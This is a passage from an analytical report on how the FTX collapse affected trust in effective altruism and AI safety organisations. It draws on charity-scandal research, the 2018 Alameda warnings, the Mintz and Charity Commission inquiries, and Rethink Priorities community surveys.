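The comparison with FTX is limited because the Hollywood studios feared punishment. A producer who hired someone under suspicion in 1952 risked a boycott or a summons from Congress. Few donors in 2023 faced similar risks for supporting a former FTX grantee, though a government official who expected hostile questions might have felt some of the same pressure.

People also think less of a wrongdoer's innocent colleagues when they themselves have nothing to fear. Pacific Standard's *Are Ties to a Notorious Institution a Career Killer?* describes an experiment in which participants read about Brett, an employee charged with corporate fraud, and then decided whether they would recommend hiring Luke, who worked at the same firm but had no part in the fraud. They viewed Luke negatively and were less likely to recommend him. The lead researcher, Sawaoka, called this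 "moral spillover".

Participants in a study like this know almost nothing about Luke except where he worked. A funder who has read a research group's papers for five years knows much more about the group, so its tie to a fraudster should affect the funder's judgment less. The experiment is probably a better guide to how a journalist or a congressional aide would react when they first hear of an AI safety group.

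### Did Oxfam's scandal hurt other charities?

*Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on charity scandals. In one of the best-documented cases, *The Times* reported in February 2018 that Oxfam staff had paid for sex in Haiti while working there after the 2010 earthquake.

The scandal clearly damaged Oxfam itself. In the next six months it lost as many regular givers as it normally loses in a year, according to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018). Its fundraisers had wrongly assumed in March that everyone who was going to react had already done so.

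Other charities seem to have suffered much less. Before the Oxfam scandal, an Australian researcher had asked a representative sample how much they trusted aid organisations, and in March 2018 a polling company put the same question to 500 people for the researcher (Devpolicy Blog, 2018). Average trust had fallen by a fifth of a point on an 11-point scale, which is small enough to be chance. A sample of 500 could miss a small fall, but it would have shown a collapse. To check whether people had failed to connect the question with Oxfam, the researcher also tested a version that named Oxfam as an example, and the answers were much the same.

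In Britain, where the story was bigger, a survey of 1,000 people found that trust in aid and development agencies had dropped from 40% to 36% in a year. If the previous year's sample was the same size, that drop is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to Sight Magazine, the report on the survey said that other kinds of charity were unaffected, and 76% of people still trusted cancer charities. Thinking less of Oxfam apparently did not make people think less of charity in general.

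Some figures look much worse. In a Charity Commission survey just after the scandal broke, nearly half of Britons said their trust in charities had fallen, according to Sight Magazine. But that share had already risen from less than a fifth in 2014 to a third in 2016, well before the Haiti scandal became public. The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* mentions a later survey in which the share of people who thought charities trustworthy dropped below 50% for the first time, and lists the collapse of Kids Company and a row over aggressive fundraising as other possible causes. Asking people whether their trust has fallen is also a poor way to measure it, because someone who has just read about a scandal is likely to say yes.

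It is also hard to say how many of the other aid agencies were innocent. Clarke's *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal* describes a crisis that spread quickly from Oxfam to other large agencies but arose from abuse at several of them. Save the Children UK expected to lose £67 million, a sixth of its income, after it withdrew from state funding amid claims about its own staff. Oxfam's scandal may have led reporters to look harder at other agencies, but those agencies were themselves to blame for some of their losses.

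A scandal can even help similar charities. Xu (2022), in *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, used the tone of media coverage to identify large reputation shocks, then matched each affected charity to others with similarly worded mission statements. Donations to the similar charities rose, seemingly because donors who cared about the cause moved their money to another group working on it. The effect disappeared when Xu grouped charities by the usual official sectors, which are too broad to show which charities a donor would treat as substitutes.

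This may be less reassuring for AI safety than it sounds. A donor who gives up on one cancer charity can choose from dozens of others, most of which have only the disease in common. In 2022 many AI safety groups had the same donors, attended the same conferences and hired from the same employers. FTX was also a donor to the whole field, so supporters had no single bad charity to leave. Xu's result fits a donor who drops one tainted grantee for another AI safety group, but not one who loses trust in the movement behind both.

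### Did the movement's ideas lead to the fraud?

Whether it makes sense to blame the whole effective altruism movement for the fraud depends largely on why Bankman-Fried committed it. In the week FTX failed, people began arguing over whether effective altruism had led him to steal.

The case that it did starts with Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. Most people value a second million dollars less than the first, so they turn down a bet that is as likely to ruin them as to double their money. A donor who wants to buy as many malaria nets as possible has less reason for caution, because the ten-thousandth net protects a child about as well as the first. Such a donor should be close to risk-neutral, which means choosing the option with the best average outcome, however widely the possible outcomes vary.

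Bankman-Fried took expected-value reasoning further than most. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and asked if he would keep playing. He said he would, with some caveats. Each round raises the average outcome by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%. But the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is roughly 1 in 840. The high average comes entirely from the rare case in which the player wins all ten rounds and ends up with 1,024 worlds.

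Explaining the theft by a taste for risk also requires the premise that good enough ends justify the means, since a gambler can stake his own money. If only consequences matter, rules against lying and stealing are worth keeping only when breaking them does more harm than good, and a man who believes he is funding the survival of humanity can persuade himself that theft does more good. Caroline Ellison's testimony supports this account. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think the usual justifications for rules such as "don't steal" worked.

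Critics on the left objected more broadly to large fortunes. The New Republic argued in November 2022 that there is no harmless way to make a billion dollars, and that a movement which tells people to get rich in order to give has already decided not to ask many questions about how they do it. On this view, MacAskill's criticism was conveniently narrow, because he condemned the misuse of customers' money but had no objection to low wages, union busting or the carbon emissions from bitcoin mining. This argument would apply equally to an honest exchange, so it does not explain why FTX stole from its customers.

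MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried had gone against what the movement taught. He posted passages from his book *What We Owe the Future*, published three months earlier, which argue that the ends do not always justify the means and that it is "particularly important to avoid doing harm". 80,000 Hours had also warned its readers not to take jobs that cause serious harm, even if they could do good with the money. Many effective altruists added that the fraud was a terrible bet even if judged only by its expected consequences, because the likely harm to its victims and to every cause Bankman-Fried supported was enormous.

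The texts do say this, and it is a good answer to anyone who claims that effective altruism officially approves of fraud. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the movement's habits of thought made fraud easier, because people can learn from the movement to calculate consequences and still ignore its warnings. The argument that fraud was a bad bet also makes honesty depend on a calculation, and someone confident that he will not be caught will get a different result.

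Bankman-Fried's messages to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, make it harder to treat him as a sincere believer. He called ethics talk "a dumb game" that people play so that "everyone likes us", and agreed that he had to be good at it because reputations depend on it. He also told her that his ethics were not entirely a front. He had just lost his company when he wrote the messages, and he was a proven liar by the time of the trial, so neither they nor what he had earlier told Ellison settles whether he was sincere. Plenty of people have stolen from customers without any philosophy, including Bernard Madoff, who did it for decades.

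The narrower charge that effective altruists helped create FTX is harder to answer. The movement persuaded Bankman-Fried to go into finance, and effective altruists lent Alameda its early money and took many of its first jobs. FTX might well never have existed without them, even if none of them ever told him to break a rule. If so, that is a reason to criticise the people who recruited, backed and promoted him, but not to blame a researcher who had merely read the same books.

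The cause of the fraud therefore matters to organisations that had nothing to do with FTX. If effective altruism's ideas tend to produce fraud, the label "effective altruist" is evidence about anyone it describes, and a donor has a reason to be wary even of a group that never took FTX's money. If Bankman-Fried stole because he was reckless and nobody could stop him, a donor can infer almost nothing from the label, and the blame should stay with him and with people who ignored warnings. Even if the ideas are at fault, there is no reason to blame AI safety researchers who were never part of the movement.

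Observers do not always make this distinction. In September 2026, nearly four years after the bankruptcy, Futrelle (2026) attacked the movement's ideas in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, under a photograph of Bankman-Fried captioned as the movement's "fraud-addled poster boy".

### How to tell FTX's effect from everything else

Several other events affected AI safety organisations around the time FTX collapsed. Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds during 2022, which shrank the fortune behind Open Philanthropy. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and the sudden interest in AI brought the field new money, recruits and critics. In early 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s, and *Time* published women's accounts of sexual harassment in the effective altruism movement. In November 2023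 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to the movement, dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

Timing helps to separate these causes. A fall in trust that began in the summer of 2022 cannot be due to FTX, and one that appeared by Christmas probably has little to do with Bostrom or *Time*. Timing alone cannot separate the effects of FTX and ChatGPT, because they came so close together. It is also less useful when decisions take months to appear in the data. If a student gave up on AI safety in November 2022, that might not show up until the following autumn's doctoral intake.

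Comparing groups with and without ties to FTX partly solves this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that donations to former grantees fell by 30% in 2023 and donations to similar groups without FTX money fell by 20%. A weak stock market would have reduced donations to both, so only the extra 10 percentage points can be attributed to the grants. But if donors blamed everyone in the movement, FTX also caused part of the 20%, and the comparison misses it. Estimating that part requires a further comparison with organisations that work on AI but have no connection to effective altruism.

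Each kind of damage calls for its own comparison.

| Source of the damage | Useful comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the money | FTX grantees and similar groups that took nothing | Grantees lose more trust |
| The effective altruism label | Groups in the movement that took nothing and AI groups outside it | Groups in the movement lose more |
| Personal ties | People who worked with Bankman-Fried and colleagues who never met him | His associates lose more, even in new jobs |
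| Shrinking for lack of money | Grantees FTX had paid in full and grantees still waiting | Those still waiting look worse until another donor steps in |

Clawbacks complicate the last comparison, since a grantee that FTX had paid in full could still lose the money later. A few dozen organisations of very different sizes also will not give estimates as precise as those researchers got from thousands of Hollywood careers, and a single large donation can dominate any average.

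A donor who stops giving, a graduate who turns down a job or an official who cancels a meeting may say that FTX was the reason. Such statements are the most direct evidence available, but people have motives for making them. FTX is a polite excuse for a funder who had already lost interest in a group's work, and a useful one for a politician who never liked AI regulation. Others will have kept quiet about FTX to avoid giving offence. A funder's memo from December 2022 rejecting a group because of FTX would be better evidence than many speeches made in 2026.

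## What did the movement's leaders know, and what did inquiries find?

In April 2018, about a year before FTX opened, four executives of Alameda Research tried to remove Sam Bankman-Fried as its head. He refused, so they left, and some of them told leading effective altruists why. Whether those leaders later deserved to lose trust depends largely on what they heard.

### The split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried had started Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They meant to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Two of the movement's donors supplied the initial funding. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether.

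The fullest account of what went wrong is TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at Alameda, told the magazine that the firm had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades and transfers than the staff could account for. Former colleagues also said that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates, and that he had registered himself as the firm's sole owner after agreeing to a 40% stake.

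The four Alameda executives set out their case against Sam Bankman-Fried in a planning document, which TIME reviewed. They accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he refused. He listened in silence, left, and refused the next day. All four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt Alameda with a few allies, including Caroline Ellison.

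### What MacAskill and others heard

According to TIME, Mac Aulay and others warned William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. The magazine relied on seven people, most of them anonymous, and on documents from the time. In one email, a senior figure in the movement wrote that MacAskill had dismissed their worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor".

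The emails and the planning document are harder to dismiss than Bouscal's account, because they date from years before FTX failed and hindsight could not have shaped them. Bouscal, a named source, had once dated Mac Aulay and remained a close friend. She said MacAskill was hostile during a phone call, but she knew about the call mainly from Mac Aulay. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier quarrels at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

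MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer the magazine's detailed questions, citing an ongoing investigation. Karnofsky did not respond. When FTX collapsed, MacAskill had written that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed both the customers and MacAskill. MacAskill did not publicly acknowledge hearing complaints about Alameda until April 2024, when he gave podcast interviews and posted *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024).

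An anonymous critic compared his account with the magazine's in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024). The two accounts differ on several points.

| Question | TIME's sources | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| When did he hear about the dispute? | Partly in the weeks before the April 2018 confrontation | Only afterwards |
| What were the complaints? | Dishonesty, unethical conduct and taking sole control of the firm | Recklessness, poor management and a habit of doubling down |
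| Did he know of relationships with subordinates? | Yes, several people told him | He heard of one relationship at Alameda, in 2022, and nothing bad about it |
| Did he threaten Mac Aulay? | Bouscal thought so | He says Mac Aulay does not think he meant to intimidate her |
| Why did Bankman-Fried leave the Centre's board in 2019? | Leaders had been debating his place on it since 2018 because of his behaviour | The board was reforming and he was busy, though some staff were unhappy with him |

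MacAskill has not denied hearing ethical complaints, so his list could be accurate but incomplete. The critic thought an incomplete list would be misleading if the magazine's report was right.

MacAskill gave a more detailed explanation for discounting the complaints. The investor most closely involved in the dispute, whom he considered the most reliable source, had kept some money in Alameda. The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail, but it and FTX became very successful and attracted well-known investors. Some of the critics then traded on FTX, took grants from the Future Fund or helped distribute its money. MacAskill showed a draft of this account to several people who had left or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

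Alameda's success was a good answer to the complaint that Bankman-Fried ran a business badly, but not to the complaint that he lied, since dishonest people can also make money. The old critics' behaviour is also weak evidence about his honesty because, as one reader of *Personal reflections on FTX* pointed out, people who stayed on good terms with FTX in 2022 stayed close to its money.

Besides ignoring old complaints, MacAskill endorsed Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk asked him by text message in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, he replied, "Very much so!" MacAskill later said he only wanted to introduce the two men and let them talk, which he could have done without the endorsement.

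### Bad character, big risks and fraud

Several leaders knew by the end of 2018 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried thought badly of him. Karnofsky, quoted in *We need an independent investigation*, has said that he heard from some of the colleagues who had left and saw reasons to worry about "low-integrity behavior". He did not think he knew enough to go around denouncing Bankman-Fried. Beckstead does not seem to have published a comparable account. A senior member of the movement told TIME that both he and MacAskill had "significant amounts of evidence that Sam was not ethically good".

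Some people had also worried that FTX might lose its customers' money. A commenter on MacAskill's post looked up his old forecasts and found that he had put the risk at 10% a year in November 2021 and 5% the following March. He was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not theft, and he lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

The same commenter knew of people who had warned that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly to prop up the price of its own tokens. Others had advised against putting FTX's name on the Future Fund. He passed all this on to one person, who had forgotten most of it by the time he checked. He doubted that much of it reached MacAskill, partly because he and others saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

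No evidence has emerged that any of the movement's leaders outside Bankman-Fried's companies knew he was stealing from customers. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, after the four executives had left. Ben West, who also left Alameda before FTX existed, points out in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023) that former employees like him could not have seen the improper dealings between Alameda and FTX. At most, they could have predicted from Bankman-Fried's character that something would go wrong. None of TIME's sources claimed to have warned of a specific crime.

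There were two hints of possible crimes, though neither concerned the theft from FTX's customers. If Bankman-Fried misreported numbers and kept bad results from investors, as alleged in the planning document, that would point to fraud against Alameda's backers. TIME does not say whether MacAskill or the others saw that document.

The other hint came in July 2022, when someone warned a private Slack group of movement leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. According to a New Yorker report cited in *We need an independent investigation*, the sender added that his reputation could get "much, much worse" and that this could hurt the movement. A member of the group recalled that few people did more than thank the sender. MacAskill says he does not remember seeing the message. By July 2024, nobody else in the group had explained publicly what, if anything,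 they did about it. The warning was a good reason to ask questions, even though an investigation does not prove a crime, and the Future Fund continued for another four months.

### The Mintz investigation

The Effective Ventures charities hired the law firm Mintz to investigate their relationship with FTX, starting in December 2022. The result mattered directly to AI safety because the charities' projects included the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

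Mintz's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including its trustees and the heads of its projects, had known about the criminal fraud. Zachary Robinson, who ran the American charity, announced this in December 2023 in *EV updates*, alongside the settlement with the FTX estate. Mintz later issued its own statement, but Effective Ventures kept the details private.

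Robinson gave two reasons for not publishing more. Witnesses had spoken in confidence and had not agreed to publication. Further disclosure could also waive legal privilege, the rule that lets a client withhold communications with its lawyers from an opponent.

Critics suspected that Mintz had examined only the charities' exposure to legal claims. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), Robinson describes a somewhat wider purpose. Effective Ventures wanted to prepare for lawsuits and show its British regulator that it was being proactive, but also to learn whether anyone had done something for which they should lose an influential position. Mintz may therefore have examined the 2018 warnings and reported on them privately. The published finding covers only knowledge of the crime, and Robinson conceded that this was not the only concern.

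The investigation also delayed MacAskill's account. He had a blog post ready in March 2023, but Mintz objected that it might influence other witnesses. He recalls the lawyers saying that the draft nearly made them consider resigning.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity on 19 December 2022. At that stage it had seen no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees but was concerned about the charity's assets, according to Civil Society's *Commission probes charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2023). The Commission set out to examine how well the trustees were protecting those assets, how they had governed the charity and how they had handled conflicts of interest.

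The Charity Commission concluded in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the charity's trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX failed. They set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money that the charity held. They also obtained from the National Crime Agency a defence against money laundering, which protects people who need to deal with money they suspect is criminal.

The Charity Commission was more critical of the charity's governance. Because Beckstead and MacAskill also had roles at the FTX Foundation, it was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or the foundation. The charity gave trustees no formal training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 it did not require them to disclose potential conflicts when they joined the board. It also failed to follow its own financial policies as its income grew. However, the Commission found no evidence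 of an unmanaged conflict over FTX's money, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the regulator's report as a finding of "no wrongdoing", a phrase the report does not use. It also quoted the conclusion that the trustees had "sought to put these things right" but left out the first half of the sentence, which refers to weaknesses in the charity and its governance. The inquiry cleared the trustees of mishandling the crisis, but its praise for their speed concerns what they did after 11 November 2022. The report does not mention Alameda or the warnings of 2018.

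### The argument over a public investigation

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American charity in 2023. The following year she explained in *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* that she had strongly disagreed with how it and the movement's leaders acted before and after the collapse. She believed some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him as a good person, then shown no interest in investigating why. She wanted an outside investigation that would publish its findings and cover mistakes as well as crimes.

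*We need an independent investigation* lists ties to Bankman-Fried that leaders had seldom mentioned since the collapse. Before he started Alameda, he had supplied at least a tenth of the money 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years, and he had also been one of the largest donors to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Anyone at those organisations who heard complaints about him in 2018 might therefore have been slower to believe them. The piece says it is very unlikely that any leader could have foreseen the fraud. It argues for an investigation because outsiders could not tell reasonable decisions from mistakes, and so could not learn from either.

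Robinson doubted that a public investigation would achieve this. The people with the most useful information had little reason to cooperate, and an investigator who promised them anonymity could publish only findings too vague to persuade anyone. Sceptics would not trust an investigator from inside the movement, and he thought an outsider would struggle to understand it. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

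Legal risk was a more immediate reason for silence. MacAskill warned that even a baseless lawsuit could cost people a lot of money and do lasting damage to their reputations. A commenter on his post said that if a claim survived the first attempt to dismiss it, the other side could demand internal documents and question leaders under oath. The commenter added that newspapers would report the accusations in a new lawsuit but might never report its dismissal. This concern was strongest before December 2023, when a settlement ended the dispute with the FTX estate but did not stop anyone else from suing.

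One participant in the discussion of Kagan's post also argued that rumours are a poor way to catch fraud, so studying how they had travelled would not help much. Oliver Habryka replied that this was a reason to investigate. He thought the movement still relied on rumour to protect itself from bad actors, and that a careful study of how rumour had failed would push people to find something better.

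Robinson was probably right that another investigator would learn little more about FTX itself. But many of the critics' questions were about the movement's leaders, who could have answered some of them without an investigator. They could have said who read the Slack warning and whether the Centre for Effective Altruism carried out an internal review relating to Alameda in 2019, as one of TIME's sources claimed. Robinson wrote in October 2024 that Effective Ventures had no plans for further investigations, and no public one seems to have followed.

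### What could a careful recipient have found out in early 2022?

Defenders of the movement asked why charities should have caught a fraud that professional investors missed. In the comments on MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), one reader called it unfair to expect grant recipients to outperform experts with far more information. Another replied that MacAskill and the Future Fund's leaders knew more than the investors did about Bankman-Fried's personality and the people around him.

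Investors also had less reason than charities to look for fraud. If a company fails, its investors lose the same money whether the founder was a thief or unlucky. An investment with a 70% chance of doubling and a 30% chance of losing everything returns $1.40 per dollar on average, so it can be worth making despite serious doubts about the founder. A charity that takes a thief's money may have to repay it and explain itself for years, so it should want stronger assurance that the donor is honest.

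Effective Ventures had a policy for vetting donors before November 2022, though Robinson could not tell how much effort anyone had put into it. The organisation has since adopted stricter checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000, but he doubts that even these would have caught FTX. The screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. He thought that finding the fraud would have taken at least an audit by experts.

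Two firms audited FTX, but their work gave only limited reason to trust its accounts. A commenter on Kagan's post cited an accounting lecturer's criticism that the firms had little experience with companies as large or complex as FTX. Neither firm gave an opinion on FTX's internal financial controls in its report for 2021. The same commenter thought a competent forensic accountant would have noticed the mixed-up bank accounts within days. That is plausible, given how much customer money went straight to Alameda, but the accountant would have needed Bankman-Fried to grant access.

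A large recipient could at least have asked. A refusal would not have proved anything, but the recipient would have learned more from it than from the confidence of other people who had not checked either. The commenter who once put the risk to customers at 10% a year lowered his estimate partly because Sequoia had invested and FTX had passed an audit. Investors of the same kind also reassured MacAskill. Another participant in the debate doubted that any group in the movement outside FTX had spent even $60,000 on investigating the company, which is less than a quarter of 1% of what Effective Ventures received from FTX in 2022.

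A researcher applying for a single grant had no such bargaining power, but could avoid relying on money that had not arrived. Even if FTX had only a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it would fail before it finished paying a three-year grant was about one in seven. Some larger organisations did not take this precaution. Robinson says that in 2022 several Effective Ventures projects spent money that FTX had promised but not yet paid, which he calls a clear mistake.

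The 2018 complaints gave MacAskill and Beckstead a reason to press for an independent audit before they associated the movement with Bankman-Fried, and to be more careful about vouching for him. They could not have worked out from those complaints that he was stealing from FTX's customers.

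## How much trust was lost inside the movement and among the public?

Nearly a third of the effective altruists who took a survey in December 2022 had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Most respondents had probably not yet heard the most damaging story about those leaders, because TIME did not publish its account of the 2018 warnings until the following March. Most of the American public had no trust in the movement to lose, because only 1% to 3% of adults could show that they knew what effective altruism was, both before and after the collapse.

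### The December 2022 survey

The main evidence from inside the movement is *FTX Community Response Survey Results* by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. The 2022 edition of its regular survey of effective altruists, the EA Survey, was already open when FTX failed. In December, Rethink Priorities worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to add questions about the crisis, and offered a separate form to people who had already finished the survey. In all, 1,312 people answered the new questions, 300 of them on the separate form. Both surveys closed on 1 January 2023.

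Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community on a ten-point scale and, from memory, their satisfaction at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points and the median from 8 to 7. Later summaries that put the fall at "0.5 to 1 point" seem to have combined these two figures.

Of the 951 people who gave both ratings, 53% gave the same score twice, 43% gave a lower score for the present and 4% gave a higher one. Among those whose score fell, two-thirds lowered it by one point and about one in nine lowered it by three or more.

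Rethink's researchers called the drop small, but several readers disagreed. One argued that people who would rate a voluntary community 3 out of 10 tend to leave it, so averages on scales like this usually fall between 7 and 9.5, and a drop of half a point is a large part of that range. The researchers later estimated that about 69% of people would say they had been happier before the collapse if they had to choose, compared with 50% if the collapse had made no difference. They reached 69% by adding the 42.7% whose score fell to half of the 53.2% whose score stayed the same. The fall was therefore widespread, but small for most people.

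### Leaders, organisations, members and ideas

The survey also asked whether the crisis had given people concerns about four aspects of effective altruism.

| Concern about | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Organisations that run or fund the movement, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours | 58% |
| The community and its norms | 55% |
| The leaders of those organisations | 48% |
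| The movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |

Two-thirds of respondents said they had no new concerns about the movement's principles. Most effective altruists apparently did not accept that their ideas had led to the fraud, though those who did had more reason to leave the movement before December.

Respondents could have concerns about an organisation and still trust it, and large majorities tended to trust each of the three organisations named in the survey. Trust was highest in Open Philanthropy and lowest in the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a separate question, 31% of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in public figures or leadership, other than people who had worked at FTX or Alameda. The survey had no direct question about trust in other members, and the nearest substitute is the question about the community and its norms.

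The most involved members were more worried than others about the organisations and their leaders, but less worried about the ideas. They also trusted the Centre for Effective Altruism less than others did, and Open Philanthropy more. The loss of trust was therefore probably not confined to people on the fringes who had only read the headlines.

People who prioritised long-term causes, including AI risk, were less concerned on all four counts than people who prioritised global poverty or mental health. These longtermists are the closest group in the survey to the people who staff and fund AI safety organisations. But their satisfaction with the movement fell about as much as everyone else's, and some of the gap in concern may be because they were happier with it to begin with.

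The crisis also made people reluctant to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. Among respondents, 38% said they were now less likely to do so, while 25% had concerns about its principles. So at least 13% had become more reluctant without reporting concerns about the principles.

Among respondents, 47% thought the movement had responded well to the collapse so far, and 21% disagreed. They split almost evenly on whether they wanted the community to look very different as a result, with 39% in favour and 42% against.

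### How reliable are the answers?

People who quit effective altruism in disgust in November were unlikely to fill in a survey for effective altruists in December. Suppose nine members of a group rate it 7 out of 10 and a tenth rates it 3, for an average of 6.6. If the tenth member leaves, the average in the next survey will be 7, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Rethink's researchers pointed out that the bias could also run the other way, because people upset by the crisis had more reason to answer questions about it. The forum version of *FTX community response survey results* reports that people who rated both long-term and near-term causes highly, a group with many newcomers, were less likely to answer the FTX questions. People who favoured only long-term causes were as likely to answer as those who favoured only near-term ones.

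The 0.54-point fall also depends on memory. Someone angry in December may remember being happier in October than they were. The EA Survey allows a partial check, because some people answered it before FTX failed and others afterwards. The researchers modelled satisfaction by response date and found that it fell once the crisis began. It also fell within each level of involvement, so the decline was not only because more involved members, who are more satisfied, tend to answer early.

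A researcher at Rethink Priorities acknowledged in the discussion that the survey's design could not easily settle what had caused the drop, but still thought it fair to blame FTX because people also reported concerns and a loss of trust that they attributed to the crisis. That seems right, since people are less likely to be wrong about whether a scandal worries them now than about how satisfied they were in October.

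### The view a year later

Rethink surveyed the movement again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, with only 398 respondents. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers) reports average satisfaction of 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. The fall of 0.22 points had an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.41, so it was probably real but could have been very small.

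The follow-up also found that respondents misremembered their earlier opinions. Those whom the researchers could match to their answers from late 2022 had given an average of 7.4 at the time, but a year later they recalled giving about 6.9. That error is nearly as large as the 0.54-point fall in the first survey. The first survey asked people to think back only weeks, so its error was probably smaller, but the 0.54-point figure still deserves some caution.

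A kinder explanation, suggested in the survey report, is that people asked about the period "shortly after the FTX collapse" were thinking of early 2023, when more had come out and they felt worse. If so, satisfaction fell further after December 2022, reached a low point that no survey measured, and had partly recovered by the end of 2023. Respondents did rate their satisfaction about a quarter of a point higher than they remembered it being after the collapse. But this would also fit a steady decline that people misremembered as a recovery.

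Trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further since 2022. The change for 80,000 Hours was too small to distinguish from chance. Most respondents still trusted all three. When asked whether they wanted more change in response to FTX than they had already seen, 46% said yes and 26% said no.

Of the respondents, 31% had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas, and 15% had stopped promoting it for a time. Only 6% had stopped promoting it for good, and fewer than 3% had stopped donating. These last two figures are probably too low, since people who had given up on EA altogether had little reason to take the survey.

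One reader of the Rethink Priorities results thought 6.77 was a poor score for a community that people choose to join, and noted that only about 12% gave it a 9 or 10. But the survey may have reached an unusually unhappy group. Some participants came through an email list and others mainly through a post on the EA Forum, which also advertised a survey about harassment. Those who came through the post were less satisfied and more likely to complain about FTX.

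### Bostrom, TIME and the other shocks

By the follow-up, members had other reasons to be unhappy. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had brought AI risk to a wide audience, apologised on 9 January 2023 for an old email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Some members found the apology inadequate, and the argument over it drew in people who had no connection to Bostrom.

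TIME's report on sexual harassment followed on 3 February, and later that month a trustee of Effective Ventures resigned after saying that he was one of the men it described. A dispute over how the non-profit Nonlinear had treated its staff began that autumn, and OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November.

The December 2022 survey closed eight days before Bostrom apologised for his email, so neither the email nor the misconduct reports can explain its results. It is therefore the cleanest measure of FTX's effect, but an incomplete one, because that effect also includes any trust lost later over TIME's report on the early warnings about Bankman-Fried, MacAskill's long silence and the trial. Later surveys include that loss, mixed with losses from other causes.

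The reasons people gave in the follow-up for being dissatisfied help separate the causes. Of the 398 respondents, 304 wrote an answer, and the researchers sorted the answers by topic and importance.

| "Very important" reason for dissatisfaction | Share of the 304 |
|---|---|
| How the movement chooses its causes | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
| Diversity, inclusion and fairness | 19% |
| Scandals of any kind | 18% |
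| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% |
| FTX, as a named scandal | 13% |
| OpenAI's board, as a named scandal | 4% |
| Harassment, as a named scandal | 3% |

Members named FTX three times as often as OpenAI, even though the OpenAI affair was only weeks old, and about four times as often as harassment. Nonlinear came up in about 1% of answers. FTX was clearly the scandal that mattered most to members, but most of those who gave reasons did not name it as a very important one.

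That 13% probably understates FTX's influence. Someone who complained about unaccountable leaders may have started to distrust them because of Bankman-Fried. Discussing the results, one of the researchers suggested that members had long deferred to the movement's central organisations, and that the crisis made them more willing to listen to other criticisms. But later scandals and older grievances must also account for some of the discontent, since members had complained about elitism, lack of diversity and the choice of causes for years before FTX failed.

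### Did satisfaction recover?

By the 2024 EA Survey, average satisfaction was almost back to its level of 2020.

| Survey | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2020 | 7.26 |
| Responses after the collapse, late 2022 | 6.99 |
| Follow-up, December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 7.11 |

The remaining gap between 2020 and 2024 is small enough to be due to chance. In 2024, 86% of respondents expected to be involved in three years, slightly more than in 2022.

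Part of this apparent recovery may come from a change in who answered. People who joined in 2024 gave an average rating of 7.55, while those who joined before 2010 gave 6.25, so the average can rise as long-standing members leave and new ones join, even if nobody regains trust. The number of people taking the EA Survey also fell from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024. Some of the missing respondents may have left the movement, though less publicity for the survey could also explain the drop. If one person had left for every nine who answered in 2024, and those who left would have rated the community at 3, including them would bring the average to 6.7.

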